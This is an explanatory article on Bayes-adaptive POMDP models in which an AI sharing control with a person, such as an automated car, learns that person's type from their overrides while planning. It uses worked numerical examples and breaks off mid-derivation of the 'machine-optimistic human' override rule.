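# Bayes-adaptive decision processes for human-AI teams: how a machine learns about its human partner while acting

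## What is a centaur, and what must its machine half work out?

In artificial intelligence research, a centaur is a person and an AI system that act together as one decision-maker. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) defines it from an outside observer's view as "two agents acting as one". If a person and an AI share control of a car, for example, a passer-by sees the car turn but not which of them chose the turn. The arrangement suits tasks where people and machines make different kinds of mistakes and can cover for each other. Unlike in ordinary automation, the outcome of anything the machine proposes depends on what the person does next, and at the start the machine has little information about what that person is like. Models from reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn to act from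 rewards, let the machine learn about the person while the two work together.

The word "centaur" comes from chess, where it became the name for a mixed team of people and computers. In 1997 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. The next year, in León, Spain, he played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in a format he named "Advanced Chess", in which each player used a PC running chess software during the game. Kasparov recalled in a 2010 essay that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. With computers the match ended 3–3, because the software cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics. In 2005 two American amateurs with three computers won an online "freestyle" tournament, which admitted any mixture of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who had computers of their own.

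Kasparov credits the amateurs' win to their skill at steering the programs. In the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology article *Artificial intelligence can offset human frailties, leading to better decisions*, Çelikok instead attributes results of this kind to grandmasters thinking they know better than the software and overriding it when they disagree. One tournament cannot show which explanation is right, and chess has changed since then. In a 2017 freestyle event, an unaided program came first and the best mixed team came third. But Çelikok and his co-authors built their model around overriding.

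In advanced chess the program advises and the person moves the pieces. Çelikok and colleagues reverse the order. At each step the machine chooses an action, the person sees the choice, and the person then either lets it happen or substitutes an action of their own. Exactly one action reaches the world. This differs from the way people mostly use AI agents today, which Unger and Narayanan, an economist and a computer scientist, describe as delegation: the user hands over a task, walks away and comes back later to check. In a centaur the person is there at every step. (The language model called Centaur, which *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) introduced to predict people's behaviour in psychology experiments, is something else.)

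### A driver and an automated car

Adaptive cruise control is a simple centaur that many people have driven. At any moment, either the driver or the system sets the car's acceleration. The system holds a set speed and slows the car to keep a gap to the vehicle in front. The driver can override it by pressing the throttle, and it resumes when they release the pedal. Touching the brake switches it off.

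Suppose the car is somewhat cleverer than that and can propose routes and overtaking manoeuvres. It may not know what the driver wants. Two people driving the same road to the same town can have different preferences, even about steering. *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* (2025) distinguishes drivers who care mostly about how closely the car follows its intended line from drivers who care mostly about whether it points in the right direction. To capture this difference, the researchers recorded ten drivers in a simulator and estimated weights for each driver separately.

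The car may not know its passenger's biases either. In the running example of the 2022 centaur work, a passenger sincerely prefers a vegan restaurant and has told the car to go there, but the shortest route passes a doughnut shop. The passenger expects to resist, but on getting close takes the wheel, stops for a doughnut and later regrets it. A car that knows only the stated goal will take the shortest route and the passenger will stop at the shop, while a car that has inferred the weakness can take a slightly longer route to avoid it.

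The machine must also work out the driver's ability, since drivers differ a good deal in how quickly and how well they take back control. *When Context Dominates* (2026), a simulator study of such takeovers, lists age, driving experience, familiarity with automation and attitude to risk among the reasons. The driver's view of the situation matters too, because someone who mistakes a wet road for an icy one, or who has missed a motorcycle that the car's sensors picked up, may share all the car's aims and still choose differently.

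Finally, people differ in how readily they intervene. Some correct every small thing the car does, while others leave it to drive. Çelikok and colleagues treat this difference as the effort it takes a person to override the automation, which is very high for someone who relies on it too much and very low for someone who hardly uses it.

All of this is usually called the person's *type*, meaning whatever the machine does not know about the person that determines how they will respond. If two drivers would react identically in every situation, the machine can treat them as the same type, even if they think differently.

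### States, values and beliefs

The standard description of a task with a sequence of choices is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has four parts: a set of states $S$ (where the car is, what is in front of it), a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s,a)$ for reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $R(s,a)$ for taking that action there. "Markov" means that the current state includes all the information from the past that is relevant to the future. A policy assigns an action to each state, and solving the MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward.

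Rewards that come later usually count for less. Exponential discounting multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\lambda^t$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1; Çelikok and colleagues gave their machine $\lambda = 0.95$ in one experiment. Two functions then do most of the work. $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ now and acting as well as possible afterwards, and $V(s)$ is the value of the best available action:

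$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \lambda \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a).$$

So $V(s) - Q(s,a)$ is the price of choosing $a$ when something better was on offer.

In an example with invented numbers, a car is behind a lorry at the last passing lane before a long stretch with no overtaking. Arriving is worth 10 and takes four steps if the car overtakes, or eight if it stays behind. Overtaking also strains the driver, and a brisk driver puts that strain at 1. For that driver, overtaking has a $Q$ of $10 \times 0.95^4 - 1$, or about 7.15, and staying has a $Q$ of $10 \times 0.95^8$, or about 6.63, so the car should overtake and would lose about 0.5 by staying. A calm driver on the same road, behind the same lorry, puts the strain at 3. Overtaking is then worth only about 5.15, so the car should stay where it is.

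Under exponential discounting, the relative weight of two rewards depends only on the time between them, not on how far away they are. People often don't discount this way. Çelikok's illustration for HIIT is a person who prefers 10 dollars now to 20 tomorrow, but prefers 20 dollars in 101 days to 10 in 100. If the person values money in proportion to its amount, no value of $\lambda$ fits both answers. The first requires a daily $\lambda$ below one half, and with such a $\lambda$ the person should take the 10 dollars the second time too. A *hyperbolic* discount of the form $1/(1+kt)$, where $t$ is the delay in days and $k$ sets the steepness, can produce the reversal. With $k = 1.5$, tomorrow's 20 dollars are worth 8 today, which is less than 10. At the longer delay, the 20 dollars are worth about 0.13 and the 10 dollars about 0.07. The passenger follows the same pattern, preferring the restaurant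 from far away but the doughnut shop up close.

An MDP assumes that the decision-maker can see the state. The driver's type is invisible, so the machine needs a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which adds a set of possible observations $\Omega$ and probabilities $O(o \mid s,a)$ for receiving each one. In place of the state the machine carries a *belief* $b$, a probability for every state it might be in. After each action and observation it revises the belief in two steps. It first moves the belief forward through $T$, because the world may have changed. It then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each state by how likely the observation was in that state and rescaling so that the total is 1:

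$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s',a)\sum_s T(s' \mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid b,a)}.$$

Back to the lorry. Suppose two thirds of drivers are brisk and one third calm, and the car has just met this one. It stays behind the lorry. Brisk drivers press the throttle in that situation 60% of the time and calm drivers 10% of the time. This driver presses it. The type does not change from one moment to the next, so the first step leaves the belief alone and Bayes' rule does the rest:

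| Type | Belief before | Chance of pressing the throttle | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk | 0.667 | 0.6 | 0.400 | 0.923 |
| Calm | 0.333 | 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.077 |

The driver's single press of the pedal raises the probability the car assigns to "brisk" from two in three to more than nine in ten. If the driver had done nothing, that probability would have fallen to 0.47, so inaction is also informative, though less so. The value of an action under a belief is its average value over the possible types, weighted by their probabilities. In this example, overtaking becomes the better choice once the probability of "brisk" passes about 0.74, so the car should stay behind the first lorry and overtake the next one. In a Bayes-adaptive model, an action's value also includes the benefit of what it will reveal.

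### One setting for everybody

A manufacturer could instead ship a single policy for all drivers. With the numbers above, the best one is to stay behind the lorry. This is worth 6.63 to every driver, whereas always overtaking is worth 6.48 on average, because the calm minority dislikes overtaking more than the brisk majority likes it. But staying behind is the wrong choice for the brisk drivers, who make up two-thirds of the total. A car that knew each driver's type would average 6.97. More careful tuning of a single policy cannot close this gap, because it comes from the differences between drivers.

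Drivers use the pedals to correct the mismatch. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) starts from a predictive cruise control that automatically slows down for curves and speed limits but keeps no record of corrections. A driver who dislikes its speed in a certain bend therefore has to correct it on every trip. The research the paper builds on found that most voluntary interventions with this system had nothing to do with traffic, because drivers just wanted a different speed. It also found that drivers who intervened more often were less satisfied.

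Averages can mislead even within one person. In *Learning from Shared-Control Overrides*, Xu, Adouane and colleagues (2026) had one experienced commuter drive three round trips on a French motorway: one with cruise control and no overriding allowed, one fully manual, and one with cruise control that the driver could override at will. The trips yielded 223 overtaking manoeuvres. The 140 in which the driver chose the acceleration fell into three groups: hard acceleration, moderate acceleration and almost none. The first two mostly began close behind a slower vehicle, and the third when the car already had enough speed. A single smooth curve fitted to all of them would flatten the hard acceleration that the driver needs to get past. The overrides also clustered where the car was close behind another vehicle and well below its target speed. One driver with a lively style is not enough to generalise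 from, but Schwager and colleagues cite a similar observation that other drivers consistently intervene at a few particular bends and not at comparable ones. A useful type therefore has to describe how a person responds in different situations, which a single score from timid to bold cannot do.

### Why not just ask?

The machine can learn a simple goal, such as a destination, from a questionnaire at the start, which takes less work than inferring it. It has to infer much of the rest because people don't know the answers themselves.

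Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested whether people want a car to drive as they do. Fifteen students drove a simulated course. In a later session they rode as passengers through parts of it in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's, and their own, disguised by changing the scenery and smoothing the steering. Nine of the fifteen preferred a style other than their own on at least one task, and overall the preferred style was significantly more defensive than the participant's own. Yet on each task between 80% and 93% chose the style they thought was closest to theirs. Depending on the task, 46% to 67% failed to identify their own driving. The correlation between preferred style and supposed own style was 0.86, but the correlation between supposed and actual own style was only 0.40.

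So a driver who tells the car to "drive like me" may mean it and still not enjoy the result. Copying how the person drives when alone at the wheel would have the same problem. The size of the effect is uncertain because the sample was small and young, the simulator gave no sensation of motion, and the difference was statistically significant on only two of the four tasks. Schwager and colleagues also point to conflicting studies on whether drivers want a car to drive the way they do.

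Answers also go out of date. *Investigating Users' Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation* (2022) lists trust in the car and the driving scenario among the factors that affect which driving style people prefer. A person's trust in the car may change over the first month. The passenger with the weakness for doughnuts is a harder case, because the true answer to "where do you want to eat?" depends on how near the doughnut shop is when the car asks.

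The remaining option is to watch how people respond while the machine is acting. Schwager and colleagues did this with 43 drivers in a simulator, adjusting the car's speed after each run, and report higher satisfaction and fewer interventions. Their algorithm starts each correction earlier on the road than the driver did and sets the speed halfway between the driver's and the car's original plan, because people tend to react late and then overcorrect. An override is fairly noisy evidence of what the person wants, so the centaur models use it to update a belief instead of treating it as an instruction for next time.

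## How can learning be treated as part of planning?

The car behind the lorry was given the frequency with which each type of driver presses the throttle, and only the driver's type was uncertain. A real car would not have those frequencies. Usually a machine has to learn them as well while acting, so an action that looks slightly worse may still be worth taking for what it reveals. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the exploration-exploitation trade-off. Much practical work handles it with a rule of thumb, such as trying a random action now and then. Ross, Pineau and colleagues (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach for Learning and Planning*, object that random exploration does not focus on what the machine needs to learn.

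Ross, Chaib-draa and Pineau first presented their alternative in a shorter paper, *Bayes-Adaptive POMDPs* (2007). They put the unknown probabilities into the hidden state of the problem, along with whatever else the machine cannot see. Learning these probabilities is then the same kind of problem as learning which driver is at the wheel, and a planner can weigh the benefits of learning them against the drawbacks. They call the result a Bayes-adaptive POMDP, or BA-POMDP.

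### Counting what happened

Take an event with a fixed list of outcomes, such as a proposal that a person can accept or reject. The machine does not know how likely each outcome is, so it keeps a count for each one. The counts $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_k$ define a *Dirichlet distribution*, which is a probability distribution over all the ways of dividing 100% among the $k$ outcomes. Its density at a particular division $(p_1, \dots, p_k)$ is proportional to $\prod_i p_i^{\phi_i - 1}$, and the expected probability of outcome $i$ is simply its share of the counts:

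$$\mathbb{E}[p_i] = \frac{\phi_i}{\phi_1 + \dots + \phi_k}.$$

When outcome $i$ happens, the machine adds 1 to $\phi_i$ and leaves the other counts alone. This follows from Bayes' rule, because applying the rule to a Dirichlet distribution gives another Dirichlet distribution with that one count raised.

The counts start above zero, as if the machine had already seen some cases, and these starting values are its prior. Accept/reject counts of (3,1) and (30,10) both give an expected acceptance rate of 75%. After one rejection, the first estimate drops to 60% and the second only to 73%. The estimate depends on the ratio of the counts, and a larger total makes it change less with each new observation.

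For a whole MDP with unknown transition probabilities, the machine keeps a count $\phi^a_{ss'}$ for every combination of state, action and next state. If it can see the states, it always knows its own counts, and the pair $(s,\phi)$ contains everything relevant to the future. That pair can therefore serve as the state of a larger MDP, with the value function

$$V(s,\phi) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \lambda \sum_{s'} \frac{\phi^a_{ss'}}{\sum_{s''}\phi^a_{ss''}}\, V(s', \phi + \delta^a_{ss'}) \Big],$$

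where $\delta^a_{ss'}$ adds 1 to the count for the transition that occurred and nothing to the others. This differs from the ordinary equation for $V$ in two places. A ratio of counts stands where $T$ used to be, and the future value on the right belongs to a machine whose counts have changed. The second difference is how an action gets credit for what it teaches.

A policy that solves this equation is *Bayes-optimal*. It has the highest expected total reward, averaged over chance and over every set of probabilities the machine considers possible. It also takes into account that the machine will learn more later. Ross and colleagues trace the approach to Richard Bellman's 1961 work on adaptive control.

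### Two mornings, two routes

In an invented example of the trade-off, a car proposes one of two routes on each of two mornings and earns 1 each time the driver accepts. The driver is known to accept the motorway 52% of the time. The car has never proposed the back road to this driver and starts with counts of (1,1) for it, which give an expected acceptance rate of 50%.

A car that maximises only today's expected acceptances proposes the motorway on both mornings, for an expected total of 1.04. The Bayes-optimal car proposes the back road first. If the driver accepts, the counts become (2,1), the estimated probability of acceptance rises to two thirds, and the car proposes the back road again. If the driver refuses, it proposes the motorway on the second morning. The expected total is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.667 + 0.5 \times 0.52$, or about 1.09. The driver is slightly less likely to accept the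 back road on the first morning, but proposing it gives a higher expected total because the car can use the driver's response to choose the second proposal.

If the car instead starts with counts of (5,5) for the back road, its estimate is still 50%, but a single acceptance would raise it only to 6/11. Trying the back road first is now worth about 1.03, less than the motorway's 1.04, so the Bayes-optimal car never tries it. Even if this driver would accept the back road nine times in ten, the car will not find out. Both cars act optimally given their own priors. Bayes-optimality means making the best use of the machine's initial beliefs, and it doesn't guarantee that those beliefs were accurate. Çelikok and colleagues attach the same condition when they describe the solution of a BA-POMDP as Bayes-optimal "with respect to the prior".

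Ross and colleagues tested how a bad prior affects performance on RockSample, a standard problem in which a rover on a small grid collects good rocks and avoids bad ones. The rover can check a rock from a distance, but it must learn how reliable its sensor is. Its prior had one count for wrong readings and $k$ counts for correct ones. With $k = 16$, the prior put the error rate at only one reading in 17, which was too low. The rover therefore relied too heavily on the sensor, earned poor rewards early on and needed about 80 episodes to get close to the best achievable result. For every value of $k$ they tried, the rewards approached the optimum within 100 episodes. That is fast enough for a rover that can repeat its task 100 times, but it may be too slow for a car whose driver could switch the system off after a week.

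### When the machine cannot see the state

In a POMDP the machine does not see which transition took place, so it does not know which count to raise. Ross and colleagues solve this by treating the correct counts as hidden too. They combine the state $s$, the transition counts $\phi$ and a second set of counts $\psi$ for observations into one *hyperstate* $(s,\phi,\psi)$. After action $a$, the probability of moving to a new hyperstate and receiving observation $o$ is

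$$\Pr(s',\phi',\psi',o \mid s,\phi,\psi,a) = \frac{\phi^a_{ss'}}{\sum_{s''}\phi^a_{ss''}} \cdot \frac{\psi^a_{s'o}}{\sum_{o'}\psi^a_{s'o'}} \cdot \mathbb{I}[\phi' = \phi + \delta^a_{ss'}] \cdot \mathbb{I}[\psi' = \psi + \delta^a_{s'o}].$$

The two fractions are the expected transition probability and the expected observation probability, each a ratio of counts. The symbol $\mathbb{I}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The last two factors therefore make the count update deterministic, adding exactly one to the count for the transition that occurred and one to the count for the observation that came with it. The reward still depends only on $s$ and $a$, not on the counts.

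Every quantity in the formula is known, so the BA-POMDP is an ordinary POMDP with an unusually large hidden state. *Scalable Planning and Learning for Multiagent POMDPs* (2014) therefore says that it "reduces the learning problem to a planning problem". A recent review, *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025), still uses this definition, splitting the transition into the same four factors. But the counts can grow without limit, so the number of hyperstates is infinite and practical planners have to approximate.

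### An attentive or distracted person

Suppose a person is either attentive or distracted, each with probability 0.5, and the machine cannot tell which. Its accept/reject counts are (3,1) for an attentive person and (1,3) for a distracted one. The machine makes a proposal and the person accepts.

Bayes' rule applies as it did for the driver behind the lorry, but with ratios of counts instead of known percentages. "Attentive" gets $0.5 \times 3/4 = 0.375$ and "distracted" gets $0.5 \times 1/4 = 0.125$. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25.

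The machine should also learn from the acceptance how often people accept, but the update depends on whether the person was attentive or distracted. If the person was attentive, the counts for attentive people become (4,1) and those for distracted people stay at (1,3). If the person was distracted, the counts for attentive people stay at (3,1) and those for distracted people become (2,3). The machine has to keep both versions, each with its own weight, because it does not know which row of the table the acceptance belongs in.

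If the person cannot change between proposals, the machine only ever has to track these two hypotheses. A second acceptance multiplies the weight of "attentive" by 4/5 and that of "distracted" by 2/5, which raises the probability of "attentive" to 0.86. A machine that treated the acceptance rates as exactly 75% and 25% would have reached 0.90. The learning machine's probability is lower because it allows for the possibility that distracted people accept more often than it initially estimated.

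People's attention does change, though. Suppose the person switches from one state to the other with a probability of 0.2 between proposals, and that the machine knows this. After the second acceptance each of the two hypotheses has split in two:

| State at first and second proposal | Weight before rescaling | Probability | Counts if attentive | Counts if distracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive, attentive | 0.75 × 0.8 × 4/5 = 0.480 | 0.756 | (5,1) | (1,3) |
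| Attentive, distracted | 0.75 × 0.2 × 1/4 = 0.038 | 0.059 | (4,1) | (2,3) |
| Distracted, attentive | 0.25 × 0.2 × 3/4 = 0.038 | 0.059 | (4,1) | (2,3) |
| Distracted, distracted | 0.25 × 0.8 × 2/5 = 0.080 | 0.126 | (3,1) | (3,3) |

The middle rows have the same counts but remain separate hypotheses because the person is now distracted in one and attentive in the other. A third proposal produces eight possible histories, and after twenty there are about a million. Some histories end in the same state with the same counts and can be merged (the eight come down to six here), so the doubling is an upper limit. Ross and colleagues prove that, in general, at most $|S|^{t+1}$ hyperstates have nonzero probability after $t$ steps, where $|S|$ is the number of ordinary states. The belief therefore always covers a finite number of hyperstates, but soon too many to track exactly. Because of this growth,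 tracking a mood that comes and goes takes much more computation than tracking a permanent trait such as a driver's taste.

In Follow, one of the original test problems from Ross and colleagues, a robot must stay close to one of two simulated people without being told which one it is following. It keeps separate counts of each person's movements. The robot's prior gave one of them a 30% chance of stepping east, when the true chance was 80%. Over 100 short episodes, the robot's estimates and rewards both improved, even though it kept only 16 hypotheses at a time. However, the simulated people moved at random with fixed probabilities, so Follow did not test learning about a partner who reacts to the machine, as a person sharing control of a car does.

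### Putting a person in place of the environment

In *Best Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Multiagent Systems with State Uncertainty*, Oliehoek and Amato (2014) extended the approach to partners who perceive, remember and decide. They describe a task from the viewpoint of one agent, here the machine, and build a model of the other agent into it. The model of the person includes the actions and observations available to them, along with three other parts. The *internal state* $I_h$ is whatever in the person's head affects their next action. The policy $\pi_h(a_h \mid I_h)$ gives the probability of each action in that internal state. The belief update $\beta_h(I_h' \mid I_h, a_h, o_h)$ describes how the internal state changes after the person does $a_h$ and perceives $o_h$.

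The person's internal state can be a memory of everything that has happened, or a single yes-or-no fact such as whether the driver has noticed the motorcycle. Unlike most game-theoretic models, this one doesn't require the person to be rational. If the person also models the machine, that adds another layer. Çelikok and colleagues avoid an infinite regress by assuming that each side already has a usable model of the other.

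With these parts in place, the dynamics that the machine faces are

$$\bar{D}(s', I_h', o_m \mid s, I_h, a_m) = \sum_{a_h}\sum_{o_h} \pi_h(a_h \mid I_h)\; T(s' \mid s, a_m, a_h)\; O(o_m, o_h \mid s', a_m, a_h)\; \beta_h(I_h' \mid I_h, a_h, o_h).$$

The left-hand side is the probability that, after the machine does $a_m$, the world is in state $s'$, the person is in internal state $I_h'$ and the machine observes $o_m$. The right-hand side is easier to read with an example, in which the numbers are again invented. A car starts to move out while a motorcycle is alongside and the driver is unaware of it. We want the probability that, a moment later, the motorcycle is still there, the car's sensors register it and the driver has noticed it.

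- $\pi_h$ is what the driver does. An unaware driver leaves the car alone with probability 0.9 and happens to brake with probability 0.1.
- $T$ is how the road changes in response to both of them. The motorcycle stays alongside with probability 0.8 if the driver does nothing and 0.4 if the driver brakes.
- $O$ is what each of them perceives. The sensors always register a motorcycle that is alongside, and the driver catches sight of it 30% of the time.
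- $\beta_h$ is what the perception does to the driver. One who catches sight of the motorcycle becomes aware of it, and one who does not stays unaware.

The machine cannot observe the driver's mental state, so the sums cover everything the driver might do and see. Doing nothing contributes $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.216$ and braking contributes $0.1 \times 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.012$, for a total of 0.228. Cases in which the driver misses the motorcycle contribute nothing, since the driver then stays unaware. The machine's reward is likewise an average over the actions the person might take.

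Oliehoek and Amato call this a *best-response model*, a POMDP whose hidden state is the pair $(s, I_h)$. Its solution is the best the machine can do with that particular person. If the machine does not know the probabilities, it can make the model Bayes-adaptive as already described. It keeps a count for each way that a pair $(s, I_h)$ and an action $a_m$ can lead to a new pair and an observation, and replaces the double sum with a ratio of these counts.

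Once the counts are in the model, $\pi_h$ and $\beta_h$ no longer appear in the dynamics, because the counts capture the person's habits together with the behaviour of the road. The reward still depends on what the person does, so Oliehoek and Amato record the person's latest action as part of the internal state. The machine can then learn to respond well to someone without working out their policy separately. The ratios of the true counts converge on the true probabilities, but Oliehoek and Amato caution that the machine never observes the true counts, and its belief about them may not converge.

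### What generic counts waste

Oliehoek and Amato's experiments show how slow this can be. In one, the machine and a partner move around a grid of four squares, and the machine scores only when the two share a square. The partner follows a simple rule of going up, then left, then staying in the corner. The machine learned faster when it knew this rule but not all of the probabilities than when it started with uniform counts over what the partner might do. With uniform counts, its score was still well short of the optimum after 250 episodes of five steps each. The result is an average of only ten runs, but the task is about as easy as such a task can be.

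A table of counts learns slowly because it treats every situation as unrelated to every other. Suppose the passenger with a weakness for doughnuts is in a town with ten doughnut shops. If the counts for "takes the wheel" and "lets the car drive on" start at (1,1) for each shop, one stop raises the predicted chance of another to two thirds at that shop but leaves it at one half at the other nine. Now suppose the machine instead considers two types of passenger, equally likely at first, one who takes the wheel near any doughnut shop 90% of the time and one who does so 10% of the time. After one stop, the probability of the first type is 90%, and the predicted chance of a stop is 82% at all ten shops. Separate counts would need four stops in a row at every shop, forty in total, to reach that level.

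This is the reasoning behind the choice that Çelikok and colleagues made for centaurs. A generic Dirichlet prior over the machine's dynamics would be the most general option, they write, but it would ignore structure. In their model a person's responses follow from the person's own view of the task, including how steeply they discount the future, and from what it costs them to override. A machine that knew these could calculate the responses. They therefore place the belief on those few unknowns, written together as a type $\theta$, and predict the person's next action by averaging over types:

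$$\Pr(a_h \mid I_h) = \sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\, \pi_h(a_h \mid I_h, \theta), \qquad b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\, \pi_h(a_h \mid I_h, \theta).$$

The second expression is Bayes' rule again. Çelikok and colleagues say this needs less data, and the doughnut arithmetic makes that plausible, but their experiments do not compare it with a machine that uses generic counts. *On Convergence and Optimality of Best-Response Learning with Policy Types* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019) describes the general form of the assumption, which is that other agents draw their policies from a specific set that an expert in the field could write down.

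There are also compromises that keep the counts but use fewer of them. In *Getting to Know One Another* (Lee, Fong and colleagues, 2020), a robot helps a person with a task while unsure of the person's goal and of what the person is able to do. The model splits each transition into two parts:

$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{\tilde a} P(s' \mid s, \tilde a)\, P(\tilde a \mid a),$$

where $\tilde a$ records whether the action succeeded or failed. The first factor is the physics of the world, which the robot knows. The second is the person's capability, and it is the only part that needs counts. With 100 states and ten actions, a full table of transitions has 100,000 entries, while successes and failures take up twenty. The robot can also carry what it has learned about a person over to a new environment with the same actions. In return, Lee and colleagues assume that an action is equally likely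 to succeed wherever the person attempts it, although they note that the model does not strictly need this.

A Bayes-adaptive model can treat a person's goal and ability as separate unknowns, because confusing the two leads to wrong conclusions. Someone who leaves a jar on the shelf may not want it, or may be unable to reach it.

Parameterised types have two drawbacks. First, a belief over types can never converge on an accurate model of a person whom none of the types describes, whereas generic counts can eventually fit any fixed pattern of behaviour that depends only on the states in the table. Second, updating the belief takes more computation. Raising a count takes one addition, but to judge how likely an override was for a given type, the machine must work out what a person of that type would do. In the model of Çelikok and colleagues, this means solving that person's planning problem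 as well as its own.

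## How does a machine plan around a person who can overrule it?

A machine needs a rule that predicts when each type of person would override it. It uses this rule to learn a person's type from their overrides and to plan, because a good proposal doesn't help if the person rejects it. The 2022 centaur model derives such a rule from a strong assumption about what people expect the machine to do next.

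### One proposal, one response, one action

In the protocol of Çelikok and colleagues, the machine proposes an action $a_m$ and the person responds with $a_h$, which is either an action of their own or a special action called *noop* ("no operation") that lets the proposal through. The action that reaches the world is the *centaur action*:

$$a_c = \begin{cases} a_m & \text{if } a_h = \textit{noop} \\ a_h & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

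The machine has to choose a proposal before it knows how the person will respond, and the person sees that proposal before responding. The machine can never remove any of the person's options, so the rules allow the person to override every proposal.

Overriding the machine has a cost $c_h$ for the person, which represents the effort of taking over and is measured in the same units as the task's rewards. If $c_h$ were zero, the person would have no reason to accept even a slightly worse proposal. The designer can also give the machine a cost, $c_m$, for each time the person overrides it. Setting $c_m$ above zero makes sense in a car, so that the car avoids forcing the driver to take control. For an automated aircraft, Çelikok and colleagues suggest instead rewarding the machine for safely provoking an override when the operator is losing attention.

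In other designs, the machine acts second. In the chess study *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026), the person chooses a move and the AI may replace it. A "gating function" sets the probability that the AI steps in at each position. A budget caps the expected fraction of moves it may replace, so the AI saves its interventions for the positions where they help most. The person in a centaur has no such budget and can override as often as they are willing to accept the penalty for doing so.

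### Three descriptions of the same task

A driver and a car can each act sensibly and still disagree, because they may be solving slightly different problems. Çelikok and colleagues therefore describe the same task in three ways.

The *objective task model* is the true model of the task. It consists of a POMDP $M$ (states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and observations) and an optimality criterion $OPT$, which specifies how rewards add up over time. Solving it exactly would give the best possible behavior, but in general nobody has it, including the machine's designer. The person and the machine each work from a *subjective task model* instead, $(M_h, OPT_h)$ for the person and $(M_m, OPT_m)$ for the machine.

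The two subjective models can differ in any part. The passenger with the weakness for doughnuts has the same map and rewards as the car but a different $OPT$, because the passenger discounts hyperbolically and the car exponentially. A driver who overestimates the danger of the fast lane has different transition probabilities from the car, and one who distrusts the car's sensors has different observation probabilities. Çelikok and colleagues expect such differences to be limited because both models approximate the same task, so the machine has fewer types to consider.

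The machine plans with its own subjective model because it has no access to the objective one. If its model is less accurate than the person's, and the person finds overriding burdensome, they may let through proposals that make the outcome worse.

### Putting the person's response into the dynamics

The best-response model of Oliehoek and Amato becomes simpler in a centaur, because only one action reaches the world. The machine's dynamics depend on $a_c$ instead of on the pair of actions:

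$$\bar{D}_m(s', I_h', o_m \mid s, I_h, a_m) = \sum_{a_h}\sum_{o_h} \pi_h(a_h \mid I_h)\; T_m(s' \mid s, a_c)\; O(o_m, o_h \mid s', a_c)\; \beta_h(I_h' \mid I_h, a_c, o_h).$$

As before, $I_h$ is the person's internal state, $\pi_h$ their policy and $\beta_h$ the way their internal state changes. The internal state now includes the proposal, since the person has seen it. The machine's observation $o_m$ includes the person's response, which it sees only afterwards. Its expected reward is

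$$\bar{R}_m(s, I_h, a_m) = \sum_{a_h} \pi_h(a_h \mid I_h)\,\big[R_m(s, a_c) - \mathbb{I}[a_h \neq \textit{noop}]\; c_m\big].$$

The planner treats the chance that the driver will overrule it as part of the uncertainty about whether an action will have its intended effect. Suppose a car proposes to overtake a lorry, and its planner assigns probability 0.7 to the driver allowing it and 0.3 to the driver keeping the car behind the lorry. If nine in ten of the attempts the driver allows succeed, the proposal gets the car past the lorry with probability $0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.63$.

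The step from here to a BA-POMDP is short. The machine doesn't know $\pi_h$ and $\beta_h$. But the person affects its world only through $a_c$, so being unsure about the person amounts to being unsure about the machine's own transition probabilities, which is the kind of uncertainty a BA-POMDP handles. Here the unknown that joins the hidden state is the type $\theta$, which consists of the person's subjective task model and their $c_h$. Writing $\bar{D}_\theta$ for the dynamics with a person of type $\theta$ gives

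$$\Pr(s', I_h', \theta', o_m \mid s, I_h, \theta, a_m) = \bar{D}_\theta(s', I_h', o_m \mid s, I_h, a_m)\; \mathbb{I}[\theta' = \theta].$$

The last factor keeps the type fixed from one step to the next. The machine can compute every term on the right for each $\theta$, so it again faces a POMDP. Solving it means weighing the reward from a proposal against the information gained from the response. Çelikok and colleagues formulate the same problem by keeping the parameters of the belief in the state, as Ross and colleagues did with counts, and updating them with Bayes' rule. The belief no longer has to be a Dirichlet distribution, so this is a BA-POMDP in a wider sense than the original.

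The same construction suits other kinds of help. *More Than Irrational* (2025) describes an AI whose hidden state combines the task's state, the person's memory and a parameter $\theta$ for their bias. The AI maximises the task reward minus a penalty for intervening, which it can avoid by not intervening. By contrast, a centaur's machine has to propose something at every step and is penalised only if the person rejects the proposal.

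### When does the person override?

The machine still needs $\pi_h$, the person's way of responding. Çelikok and colleagues propose the *machine-optimistic human*, who assumes that the machine will agree with them from the next step onwards, so that if they override it now, they will never have to do it again. Çelikok and colleagues consider it unrealistic, given the limits of human cognition, to assume instead that people have a perfect model of the machine and plan their overrides around it. The psychological research cited for the optimism assumption shows that people are commonly optimistic in general, but not that they are optimistic about machines.

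Let $b_h$ be the person's belief about the state, and let $Q_h$ and $V_h$ be the value functions that solve the person's subjective task model. After seeing the proposal $a_m$, the person compares two options.

1. They can let it through. Then $a_m$ happens, they pay nothing, and from the next step on everything goes as they would have done it themselves. By the definition of $Q$, this is worth $Q_h(b_h, a_m)$.
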